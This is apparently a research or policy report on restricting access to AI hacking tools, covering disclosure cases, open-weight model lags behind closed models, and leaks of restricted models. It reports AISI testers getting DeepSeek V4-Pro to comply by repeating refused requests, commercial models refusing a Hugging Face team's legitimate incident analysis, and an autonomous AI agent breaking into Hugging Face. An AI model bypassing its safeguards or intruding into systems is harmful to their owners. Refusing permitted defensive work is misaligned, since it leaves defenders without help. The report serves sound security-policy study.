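Google's DeepMind and Project Zero teams built Big Sleep, an AI agent that finds software flaws. Google avoided the ownership problem by choosing which software to examine and reporting the flaws privately to the maintainers. In 2024 the agent found a flaw in SQLite, a database engine that runs inside most phones and web browsers. The developers fixed it the day they got the report, before the faulty code had reached an official release. In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, one that attackers already knew about and, in Google's view, were about to use.

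CodeMender, which Google DeepMind announced in October 2025, also writes the fix. Over the previous six months, Google had contributed 72 of its patches to open-source projects, and researchers had checked each one before sending it. CodeMender can also rewrite code so that a whole class of flaw becomes harmless. Such a patch reveals less than an ordinary one because it does not point to any particular flaw.

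With no customers choosing targets, nobody could use these agents to search a stranger's code. The drawback is that while Google could examine public code it considered important, it could not examine a booking system that a hospital wrote for itself. Claude Security can examine that system if the hospital is a customer.

Deny by Default, the strictest approach to differential access, includes High-Capability Adversarial Testing as a Service (Scheme D), a design for models too dangerous even for most vetted users. A developer or government keeps the model and, with clients' permission, uses it to attack their systems as a hostile state would. The clients are companies that many others depend on, and they learn where their defences failed. Human teams need weeks or months for such an exercise and few people have the skills, so an automated service could reach many more organisations.

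Scheme D requires clients to trust the tester a great deal, because it may need access to their most sensitive systems. If the tester is a government, clients may fear that its spies will keep the flaws it finds for their own use or that its regulators will penalise the company for them. A private operator would have to recover its costs, and its prices might exclude the organisations that need testing most. The operator might also be able to share only redacted lessons, because anyone who read a full account of a successful attack could learn the technique.

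### What a patch gives away

A patch changes the flawed code, so someone who compares the old and new versions of a program can see roughly where the flaw was. In 2008 David Brumley, Pongsin Poosankam, Dawn Song and Jiang Zheng showed in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation Is Possible* that software could do much of this work. Their system did not work for every flaw, but it produced exploits for five Microsoft programs from the official patches, in most cases within minutes. The researchers warned that sending a patch to users in stages let the first recipients attack those still waiting.

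Patching remained worthwhile because skilled people still needed some time to turn most patches into exploits. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maintainer about a flaw privately and allows time for a fix, usually 90 days, before publishing. Landolt and colleagues give three conditions for this to work: attackers must not already know about the flaw, the maintainer must patch it before anyone else finds it, and turning the patch into an exploit must take longer than most users need to install it.

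AI agents are making all of these conditions harder to meet. Landolt and colleagues, citing earlier studies, report that the time needed to turn a patch into an exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours. Of the flaws that the security company VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2025, attackers had exploited nearly a third on or before the day of publication. Some of those attackers had found the flaws themselves, so the count does not isolate the effect of patches.

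In Landolt and colleagues' game-theoretic model, releasing a patch starts two processes. Users begin to install it, which reduces the damage an attack can do, and the patch gives attackers a second way to develop an exploit. The outcome depends on which process is faster, and that varies with the software. When a company patches a program that only it uses, outsiders never see the patch, and the company can install it the same day. When software runs on millions of other people's machines, the patch is public from the start, and the developer cannot install it for everyone.

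Two projects seeking funding can have the same access rules but carry different risks. A tool that repairs customers' private code gives outsiders almost nothing. One that repairs widely shared code may do more good, but only if its operator plans how the patch will reach users.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) recounts how, on 11 August, the security firm Calif reported a way to take over PHP servers without logging in. Calif was auditing PHP through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted cybersecurity models. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day, and on 24 August another security firm, Wiz, reported further ways to exploit it. PHP's developers had seen the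 first signs of the problem in 2024, but they had found no practical attack, could not agree on a repair, and let the work stall.

Fixing the flaws, which researchers named PHP2Shell, took more than 10,000 lines of new code and changes to about 200 files, according to Pearlman (2026) in *PHP2Shell*. The group working on the fix kept the flaws secret for ten weeks. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) describes the group's plan to get the fix to the biggest web hosts before releasing it publicly.

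*Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on 20 October a user of the forum Hacker News posted the flaws' identification numbers, which were supposed to stay secret until the patches were ready. The user also wrote that the flaws allowed attackers to take over servers, affected versions going back to PHP 5, and had the maximum severity score of 10. The PHP team's own score was 9.2. According to Pearlman, Calif then published a video of its exploit by mistake. The next morning Chainguard, a company that distributes ready-built software, released patched copies of PHP about six hours ahead of schedule. Chainguard said that it was already seeing attempted attacks and had made a judgement call.

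PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026) reports that the PHP team released the patches on 21 October, a day earlier than it had intended. By then, governments across Europe were taking servers offline. Many other sites also went offline as a precaution, according to Krazit's *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* (2026). The EU's computer emergency team had advised organisations to consider disconnecting exposed applications if they could not patch immediately. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes how, after the release, other operators spent a day finding out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new version, and how to tell whether they had received it.

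Some attackers did not need the leak. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the forum post. Whittaker infers that a few highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Independent discovery is plausible, since Calif and OpenAI had reported the same flaw on the same day.

Arghire reports "mass activity" shortly after the patches came out, while Whittaker, writing on 30 October, saw no wave of mass hacks. Both can be right if many attackers tried and few succeeded. Sanabria, a security practitioner, wrote in the second week that he had seen evidence of attacks on decoy servers but none of breaches, and that the public exploit code did not appear to work. SC Media UK's headline, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, fits that account. In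 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

The PHP case is therefore weaker evidence against releasing patches than it first appeared. Attackers could study the fix starting on 21 October, and no mass attack had followed more than a week later. But these flaws were unusually hard to exploit, and Whittaker attributes the outcome partly to luck. If an easier flaw had leaked in the same way, attackers could have had a working exploit before most sites had the patch.

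Installation will probably take much longer than the emergency did. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP, and in the same week Infosecurity Magazine reported a finding by the credit-rating company Moody's that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. The first fix was also incomplete, and the PHP team had to repair it on 19 November in a release that dealt with seven critical flaws (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Organisations that had promptly installed the October patch therefore had to patch again.

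### Ranking outputs by what they reveal

The PHP case involved four kinds of output, and they differ in how much work they leave for an attacker.

| Output | What an attacker learns from it | Example from the PHP case | Who should get it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | That a flaw or an attack exists, and perhaps in which product | The identification numbers and severity score posted on 20 October | Anyone who can act on it |
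| Patch | Roughly where the flaw was | The fixed copies that Chainguard released early | All users, as close to the same time as possible |
| Flaw report | Where the flaw is and often how to trigger it | Calif's private report of 11 August | The maintainer alone, until a patch is ready |
| Working exploit | A finished means of attack | The exploits that Calif and Trail of Bits, another security firm, kept back | Only those who must confirm the flaw or test the fix |

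The researchers who had working exploits followed this order. According to Sanabria, they kept the exploits private even after the patches were public, so each attacker had to do the remaining work alone.

By this ranking, Claude Security reveals more than its description as a patching tool suggests, because each finding is a flaw report with a suggested patch attached. That is reasonable when the customer owns the code, since the owner needs to understand the problem. A product that returns only patches reveals less, so it would be safer when the operator cannot check whether the customer owns the code.

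When a flaw becomes public before a patch exists, users are exposed and can do little about it. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) describes another PHP flaw that became public two days after the October release, with a fix expected only in the November release, nearly four weeks later. Large numbers of private reports can also cause trouble. Between July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that proved invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. An operator that runs a powerful scanner over other people's code can fill a small team's time with such reports, so it should confirm its findings first and, where possible, send a tested patch with each one.

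Alerts are the safest of the four, except when a product gives them on demand. An attacker who subscribes to a malware detector can test a new program against it and adjust the program until the alerts stop. The attacker has no access to the underlying model and learns only "yes" or "no" each time, but enough answers can be useful. Operators of these products therefore need to watch for customers who submit many slightly different versions of the same file.

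### When there is no patch to send

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had independently found weaknesses in cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so the companies could not fix them with a patch. Organisations have to replace the affected methods with post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. These standards use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

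Replacing cryptography takes far longer than installing an update. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected this to take several more years for their own systems, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. If they had published a full report in December, even their own systems would have been exposed for months.

They therefore gave the public only an alert. They had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. In 2025, the designers of Scheme D had similarly suggested that an operator might limit what it disclosed about flaws that were difficult to fix.

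Anthropic had handled earlier cryptographic results differently. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described two attacks that the company's researchers had found using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them let cryptographers learn from the work without giving criminals a target.

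Attackers can still learn from the December alert that AI models can find such weaknesses, and that the post-quantum standards are the wrong place to look for them. Two companies made the discovery separately, and they acknowledge in their statement that laboratories outside America also do research. Outsiders cannot tell how long the secret will last.

Secrecy also makes the defenders' work harder. The statement does not name the affected methods, so an administrator with hundreds of systems cannot use it to decide which to replace first. Outside cryptographers cannot check how serious the weaknesses are or look for a simpler temporary defence. Withholding the details is still easier to justify here than for an ordinary software flaw, because publication would help attackers at once, while most defenders would need months or years to respond. If the weaknesses affect encryption, even a fast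 migration would not protect messages recorded before the switch from anyone who later rediscovered the attack.

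## Keeping model weights closed, and how soon substitutes arrive

Vetting and output-only release both depend on the developer keeping the model's weights private. If anyone can download the model, they can skip the checks and run it themselves. Other developers can still build a model of similar ability, so closed weights give defenders only a delay. The value of a restriction depends on how long that delay lasts and whom it holds back.

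### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, explains that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the controls of a hosted service, including the ability to repair safeguards. When Anthropic had to strengthen Fable 5's safeguards in June, it could add a classifier before putting the model back online. If the weights had been public, Anthropic could not have made people running their own copies install the classifier, and it would have had no record of what they did.

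Developers build some safeguards into the weights by training models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo this with further training. Attackers may not need to retrain the model. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers repeated the request a few times until it complied. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, would help develop exploits with its safeguards in place.

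Open-weight models can also be cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are advertised prices and cover only the use of the model, but a low price per attempt lets an attacker afford many failures. Running a large model on one's own hardware is harder. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, recommends at least 64 specialised processors for its Kimi K3, which puts private use beyond most small hospitals and many small criminal groups.

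A developer can try to estimate the damage before releasing a model's weights. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models for harmful uses before their 2025 release to see how dangerous they could become. Such a test covers only the methods known at the time, while the copies remain available to anyone who later finds a better method. If thieves published stolen weights, the developer would lose control of them just as permanently ("How restricted tools have leaked").

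### Why closed weights give only a delay

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* describes three scenarios for access to advanced AI. Under controlled access, one or a few organisations have the most capable models and decide who may use them. Their lead could come from high training costs, a secret algorithm, a new chip design or special data. The paper suggests that governments could use classified data and tools to stay ahead in offensive hacking even if they don't lead in AI generally.

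Under limited control, a few companies still provide the capable services, but they have too many users to police, or users they reject can go to a less scrupulous provider. In the third scenario, models proliferate because they have become cheap to reproduce or because a developer has published one. Closed products that run on customers' own machines can also lead to proliferation, since the seller can choose its customers but can do little to monitor them.

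All three scenarios now exist. Anthropic controls access to its Mythos models, several companies offer weaker or more heavily filtered models to the public, and anyone can download the Chinese open-weight models. An attacker gains no advantage from a better model on a task that a weaker one can already do. A criminal who breaks into badly maintained servers may have had an adequate substitute for Mythos before Anthropic announced it.

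Attackers can also build their own tool around a model they already have. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models alone understates the danger, because much of an attacker's capability comes from the software and tools around the model. It says that by mid-August, suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous hacking tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen sells cyber services and urges faster spending on them, so its broader warnings should be treated with some caution.

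Hosted models may help rivals catch up through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models in tests by two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep. Graphistry's researchers suggested that Z.ai might have distilled it from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but this is unproven. If rivals often catch up this way, limiting who can see a model's outputs slows the development of substitutes as well as direct misuse.

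### Anthropic's forecast and the evidence since

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have "Mythos-class models" within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already reached that level in April, but OpenAI kept the model's weights closed. Open-weight models better indicate when attackers can get a substitute that no company controls.

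| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | 70 short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | The same 70 tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
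| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Attacks on three better-protected simulated networks | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 4.5 months |

AISI, which ran all of these tests, had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The estimate depends on the test. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the 32-step attack than a mid-range Anthropic model seven months older, and CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the frontier across all its abilities.

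In July, open-weight models were still well short of Mythos. CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which on average reached step 17 of the 32-step attack, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. The testers also gave it 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that could run an attacker's code, while the best models produced one for 20 flaws on average.

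Z.ai narrowed the gap in August with GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the model beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws and came just behind them at writing exploits. Z.ai at first gave the model only to selected security partners, but their head start ended within weeks, when Z.ai published the weights.

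The clearest match came in the autumn. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level on AISI's new simulated networks. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on a small company network with up-to-date antivirus software, Kimi completed a 23-step attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. When the attack started from outside a more tightly secured version of the network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Kimi refused no requests, even though the testers had not altered it, and each successful run cost about $42.

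The simulated networks had no staff responding to the attack, and the first two contained deliberate weaknesses. Neither model could break into a third network with no known weaknesses, though OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra models broke into it in every completed run. The tests also left out exploit development, the skill that first drew attention to Mythos. The tests show that an attacker can now download a model that can replace Mythos 5 for attacks on modestly defended networks, but not for everything Mythos 5 can do.

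By this evidence, Anthropic's forecast was roughly right, though the first substitutes came early. OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot all reached or approached the Mythos level within the six months, and two of them published weights. Three companies are fewer than the "many" in the forecast, but attackers need only one model with published weights. Glasswing members had a lead of five to eight months over users of open weights, counting from the project's launch in April. The length depends on whether GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 is counted as the equal of Mythos.

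A developer could keep vetted defenders some months ahead by giving them each new model, but it cannot stop older abilities from spreading. AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027. Restriction is also limited when a grant funds a tool built on an open-weight model, because it protects only what the project adds to the model.

### A model of who is delayed

The date when weights appear only roughly indicates when a particular attacker or defender can use them. Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a restriction delays only those who lack another route to the same ability. A state may steal a model or build its own, while a small charity may go without.

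The paper compares four policies: controlled access, a defender-first period followed by publication, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. It distinguishes sophisticated attackers, who seek substitutes, from opportunistic ones, who use whatever is easily available. The defenders are scattered maintainers and organisations.

Under a restriction, each actor finds an adequate substitute at a random time. Sophisticated attackers find one at a rate of *s* per year and defenders at a rate of *d* per year, so their average waits are 1/*s* and 1/*d* years. When an actor has several independent routes to a substitute, the rates add up. For example, if theft would succeed on average once in four years, distillation once in two years and a foreign release twice a year, the combined rate would be 2.75 per year and the average wait about 4.4 months. Blocking distillation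 entirely would extend the wait only to 5.3 months, because foreign releases are much more frequent.

Commey derives five main results, written here with simpler letters.

1. **Access inversion.** With a discount rate *r*, which makes access next year count for less than access now, an attacker can expect *s* / [*r*(*s* + *r*)] discounted years of access under a restriction. The same formula with *d* applies to defenders. Restriction therefore gives sophisticated attackers more access than defenders exactly when *s* > *d*.

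2. **Unequal gains from release.** After *t* years of restriction, an attacker still lacks a substitute with probability exp(−*st*), and a defender with probability exp(−*dt*). These probabilities are also what immediate release would add to each side's chance of having the capability by then. If it is equally useful to both, release helps whichever side finds substitutes more slowly. If it is *k* times as useful to attackers, defenders gain more only when *k* < exp[(*s* − *d*)*t*].

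3. **A threshold for release.** Let θ be the yearly net loss from release when attackers have no other source, as a share of the yearly harm the capability would let them do. If θ lies between 0 and 1, controlled access is better while *s* is below *r*θ/(1 − θ), and release is better above it. With *r* = 0.35 and θ = 0.8, the threshold is 1.4 per year, an average wait of between eight and nine months.

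4. **The value of many defenders.** When each additional participant makes defence more productive, the threshold for release falls, provided that (1 − *f*)*N* > *nd*/(*d* + *r*). Here *N* and *n* are the reach of defence with and without release, and *f* is the share of defensive value lost because safeguards block legitimate work.

5. **A credible head start.** Suppose chosen defenders put protection in place at rate μ per year and have a head start of *T* years. The chance that they finish before attackers find a substitute and before the head start ends is [μ/(μ + *s*)] × [1 − exp(−(μ + *s*)*T*)]. As *s* grows, this chance falls towards zero.

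The second result can favor keeping the weights closed. If attackers rarely find substitutes (*s* = 0.2) and defenders find them quickly (*d* = 1.5), release adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers' chance over a year as to the defenders'. By the fifth result, even a long head start may be nearly useless. When attackers need three months on average and defenders need two years, a one-year head start succeeds about 11% of the time, and a longer one cannot raise the success rate above one in nine.

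Commey also considers an adversary that already has a substitute, in which case restricting the model gives up some defence without weakening that adversary. Release is better if *h* + *b* − *c* > *rI*, where *h* is the yearly harm that newly equipped defenders prevent, *b* the other yearly benefits, *c* the added misuse by opportunistic attackers and *I* the one-time loss from being unable to recall the weights. A sophisticated user will strip out removable safeguards, but they may still deter casual misuse, and they are worth including if that benefit outweighs the legitimate work they obstruct.

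None of this makes release the right choice in general. Commey ran the full model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first period in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, and a wider range of assumptions raised the share for controlled access to 32.3%. Controlled access came out best in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was low and 38.2% when it was high.

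### A state, a criminal group and a small defender

Suppose a developer restricts a tool that finds software flaws, and the tool is equally useful to a state agency, an organised criminal group and a small defender, such as a charity that maintains clinic software. In this invented example, the agency needs three months on average to find a substitute, the criminal group a year, and the small defender two years.

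| | State agency | Criminal group | Small defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait under restriction | 3 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| Rate per year | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a substitute within a year | 98% | 63% | 39% |
| Increase in that chance if the developer releases the tool now | 2 points | 37 points | 61 points |

The restriction barely delays the state, and it delays the charity more than the criminals. If the charity prevents as much harm with the tool as each attacker causes with it, release is better, by 61 points to 39, before accounting for the fact that release can't be undone. If each attacker causes more than about 1.6 times as much harm as the charity prevents, restriction is better.

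The result also depends on how soon criminals could find a substitute. If they would need three years on average, release would raise their chance of having such a tool within a year by 72 percentage points, and restriction would be better even if harm and protection were equal. For amateurs who would never look for a substitute, release would raise that chance by the full 100 points. Restriction is therefore easier to justify against unskilled attackers than against a state.

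The developer could instead give the tool first to a software vendor that takes about five months on average to protect its customers. With a six-month head start, the vendor has a 37% chance of finishing before the state finds a substitute and a 59% chance of finishing before the criminals find one. A one-year head start raises the chance against the criminals to 69%, but the chance against the state only to 38%. The section "When a head start helps defenders" covers how long to wait.

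The arithmetic treats the three waits as independent, but often they aren't. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1, it ended the wait for criminals and charities on the same day. Commey acknowledges that the paper's model excludes such common shocks. After a shared release, whoever can put the AI model to use first has the advantage. In the paper's baseline case, immediate release with safeguards was better than a defender-first period only when defenders put the AI model to use sooner than sophisticated attackers did.

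### Evidence for a release decision

AISI's lag of four to seven months is not an estimate of *s* or *d*, because a criminal group may take months to use a model it can download today, or may have bought access to an equivalent earlier. Commey found no measurements of how long sophisticated attackers or ordinary defenders take to get a usable substitute, and treats all the numbers in the paper's model as illustrations. The paper sets out the minimum evidence each kind of decision-maker should collect.

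- **The developer** should identify each group's substitutes, test what the model can do after malicious retraining, and estimate how many new users a release would enable. It also needs to know how much safeguards hinder legitimate work and what the worst outcomes might be.
- **Cloud and API providers** should record how often banned users return, how concentrated abuse is, how often safeguards block real incident responders, and whether rejected users move to other services.
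- **An organisation adopting the model** should compare the full cost of hosted and local use, its need to keep data private, and its own ability to secure the system.
- **Security teams and open-source maintainers** should measure the time from access to a tested patch, how many projects have someone to apply it, how fast users install it, and how much attackers learn from it.
- **Regulators** should track substitutes worldwide, concentration among providers, incidents, and whether rules can be enforced across borders.

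Commey wants whoever decides on release to state a time horizon, list the affected groups and give each group's chance of access with and without release. Commey also wants them to say in advance what would reopen the question, such as new foreign weights, a large fall in running costs, or defenders failing to deploy the protection they promised. A funder could ask for the same from an applicant who says a restriction "buys time". The claim has little support if the applicant cannot say whom the restriction delays or for how long.

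Companies that publish model weights have commercial motives, just as companies that sell restricted access do. Publishing may make a company more popular or undercut a competitor while others are harmed by misuse. A developer's preference is therefore weak evidence for either publishing weights or keeping them closed.

### The case for open tools

Buterin's argument for open defence is more about power than speed. In *d/acc* he writes that "the center is often itself the source of risk", and cites the World Health Organization's slowness to accept that Covid spreads through the air. The export-control directive of June showed a similar weakness in central control of AI tools, because vetted defenders lost access to Mythos 5, which nobody could have withdrawn from a hospital running its own copy.

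Local copies also let defenders work on data they cannot send elsewhere. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later traced the attack mainly to one of its internal research models. Commey recounts that Hugging Face's response team wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the commercial models it tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team then did the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company.

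This is good evidence that closed services can fail defenders in an emergency, though a single incident cannot show how often they do. The refusals came from ordinary commercial safeguards. A vetted account with looser safeguards might have worked, but the defenders would still have had to send the evidence to an outside company.

Open weights also allow outside scrutiny. AISI's transparency researchers need direct access to weights for some of their work, and users can test a local model without the developer's permission. Buterin similarly objects to closed biotechnology because he thinks secrecy lets companies resist public examination. A vetting programme can admit independent researchers, but then the developer decides who can examine its product.

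For a funder, the most important advantage of open weights may be that they can reach more defenders. A vetted programme cannot admit everyone who maintains useful software, and many maintainers will never apply. Commey notes that these maintainers cover programs, languages and countries that a few large firms would miss. The benefit depends on people using the model for defence, and small organisations that lack the staff to use a restricted model would often struggle to run a downloaded one too.

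Opponents of restriction can also point out that by early October, the weights of GLM-5.3, a Mythos-class model, had been public for more than a month with little visible change. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued at the time that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had published Mythos in April. He reconsidered after a wave of serious flaws that month, including those in PHP. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits to being nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word.

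His evidence counts against predictions of immediate disaster. It is weaker evidence against slower harm, since attackers may need months to turn flaws into working operations and victims may take even longer to notice a break-in. Lambert himself cites the research group Epoch AI, which used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. An attacker would still have to lure people to the site, but could use the model for the hardest part. What happened in October also doesn't show what would have happened in April, because by October defenders had spent months finding and fixing flaws with restricted models.

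Buterin thinks laptops will probably match today's supercomputers within five years, so he regards limits on AI as temporary. He still thinks a delay of one or two years at a critical moment could be extremely valuable, provided the limits apply to everyone equally.

He also warns that open defensive tools are hard to pay for, because giving up central control rules out many ways of making money. Philanthropic and public money can pay for them instead, and a funder can make openness a condition of support, as the US defence research agency DARPA has done ("Turning the access criterion into a funding decision"). This is a strong reason to fund open tools that are of little use to attackers, but a weaker one when a tool would help them a lot, because the funder could not correct a mistake after release.

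As an option between hosting a model and publishing its weights, Commey suggests that critical infrastructure operators and national incident responders keep a vetted model on their own systems for work that hosted services refuse. The weights would not have to be public, and the model would keep working if a provider withdrew its service. But every operator with a copy would have to protect it from theft.

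## How restricted tools have leaked

An attacker who obtains a restricted tool does not have to wait for another company to publish a substitute. In a leak of use, an unapproved person sends requests to a model that still runs on the developer's servers. In a leak of a copy, the person obtains the weights, the program or the secret information. The developer can close the account the same day it discovers a leak of use, but it cannot recall a leaked copy.

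How a developer distributes a tool largely determines what can leak. Members of Project Glasswing use Mythos over the internet and never hold its weights, so a careless member can leak only access to the model and its existing outputs. Only Anthropic or a cloud company that hosts the model could leak a copy of the weights. If a developer sends the program or the weights to each approved user, any of those users can leak a copy.

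### Where leaks start

- **The developer.** Outsiders break in, or staff leave something exposed. Fortune first learned that Mythos existed from details sitting in a publicly accessible database, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, recalls. That lapse revealed information about the model and gave nobody the use of it.
- **Its contractors.** Outside firms test models and prepare training data, often before release. The developer depends on their security without running it.
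- **An admitted organisation.** A member passes the tool on, shares its accounts too widely or gets hacked.
- **An insider.** Someone with proper access sells it or gives it away.
- **An account obtained under false pretences.** An attacker poses as a defender, or pays a respectable company to apply.

A leak through a contractor that tests models for dangerous abilities could expose a more dangerous version of a model than a leak through an ordinary customer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that models in cybersecurity tests normally run without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released models, because the testers want to see what the model can do.

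### Mythos Preview in April 2026

Two weeks after Project Glasswing began on 7 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly since launch day. Bloomberg relied on documents and a source who asked not to be named. The group also gave Bloomberg's reporters screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

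SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that one member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group combined that person's access with a guess about where Anthropic hosted the new model, based on information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group did not have to defeat the security of Anthropic's own systems or of any Glasswing member.

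The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* mentions simple websites and reports that the users also claimed to have reached other unreleased Anthropic models. They described themselves as curious. Outsiders have only the group's word and Bloomberg's source for this, and Anthropic's logs would be the best check. Building websites is unlikely to alert a monitoring system that looks for attacks, which may help explain why the access lasted.

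Despite the headlines, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or of activity beyond that environment, and it did not name the vendor. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* described the full scope as unclear while the investigation continued. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome, so outsiders don't know when the access ended or how many people had it.

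By these accounts, the restriction failed within a day of the announcement, and unauthorized access continued for at least two weeks. Nobody has reported any damage. In practice, Glasswing's members kept their head start by luck, because these users did not want to attack anyone.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen". He reasoned that about 40 companies had the model and that thousands of people inside them could probably reach it. His point about numbers is sound, although this leak came from outside the companies he was counting. He also said that if a random Discord forum had got in, China already had too. That is a guess, because the hobbyists' success shows only that a capable spy agency could have used the same route.

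### The October intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

On 26 October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) explains in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that Cathedral was working under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme, which lets outside researchers test the company's systems and report what they find. The agents got in through software that Anthropic buys from other companies for administration, sales, human resources and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

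Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of these systems. It said the agents never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude, and that it had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and cut off access the same day. The companies disagree about how serious the findings were and whether Cathedral disclosed all of its testing, and both have an interest in the answer. Cathedral was only months old, and Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, notes that investors already valued it at $1.4 billion and that at least three federal agencies were paying for its services.

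This was not a leak of a restricted tool, and it is weak evidence that thieves could take Mythos's weights. Anthropic says that Cathedral spent days trying to break into its software and gave up before turning to a supplier's. If so, that is some evidence that Anthropic guards its own systems better than its suppliers guard theirs. An unnamed Trump administration official told the Washington Post that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China might not be far behind. That seems fair for the business systems, but it does not follow for the weights, which Anthropic has much more reason to isolate.

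The episode doesn't prove that the weights are safe, either. Cathedral's people were authorised testers who say they kept their access to a minimum, but a hostile state could use the same salaries and messages to work out which employees handle the weights and which of them might take a bribe. Spies may also target staff directly. In October, police arrested a man accused of bugging an executive conference room at OpenAI, though he has pleaded not guilty.

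### Earlier restricted programmes

Older programmes have had more time to fail, and investigators have had more time to trace the damage.

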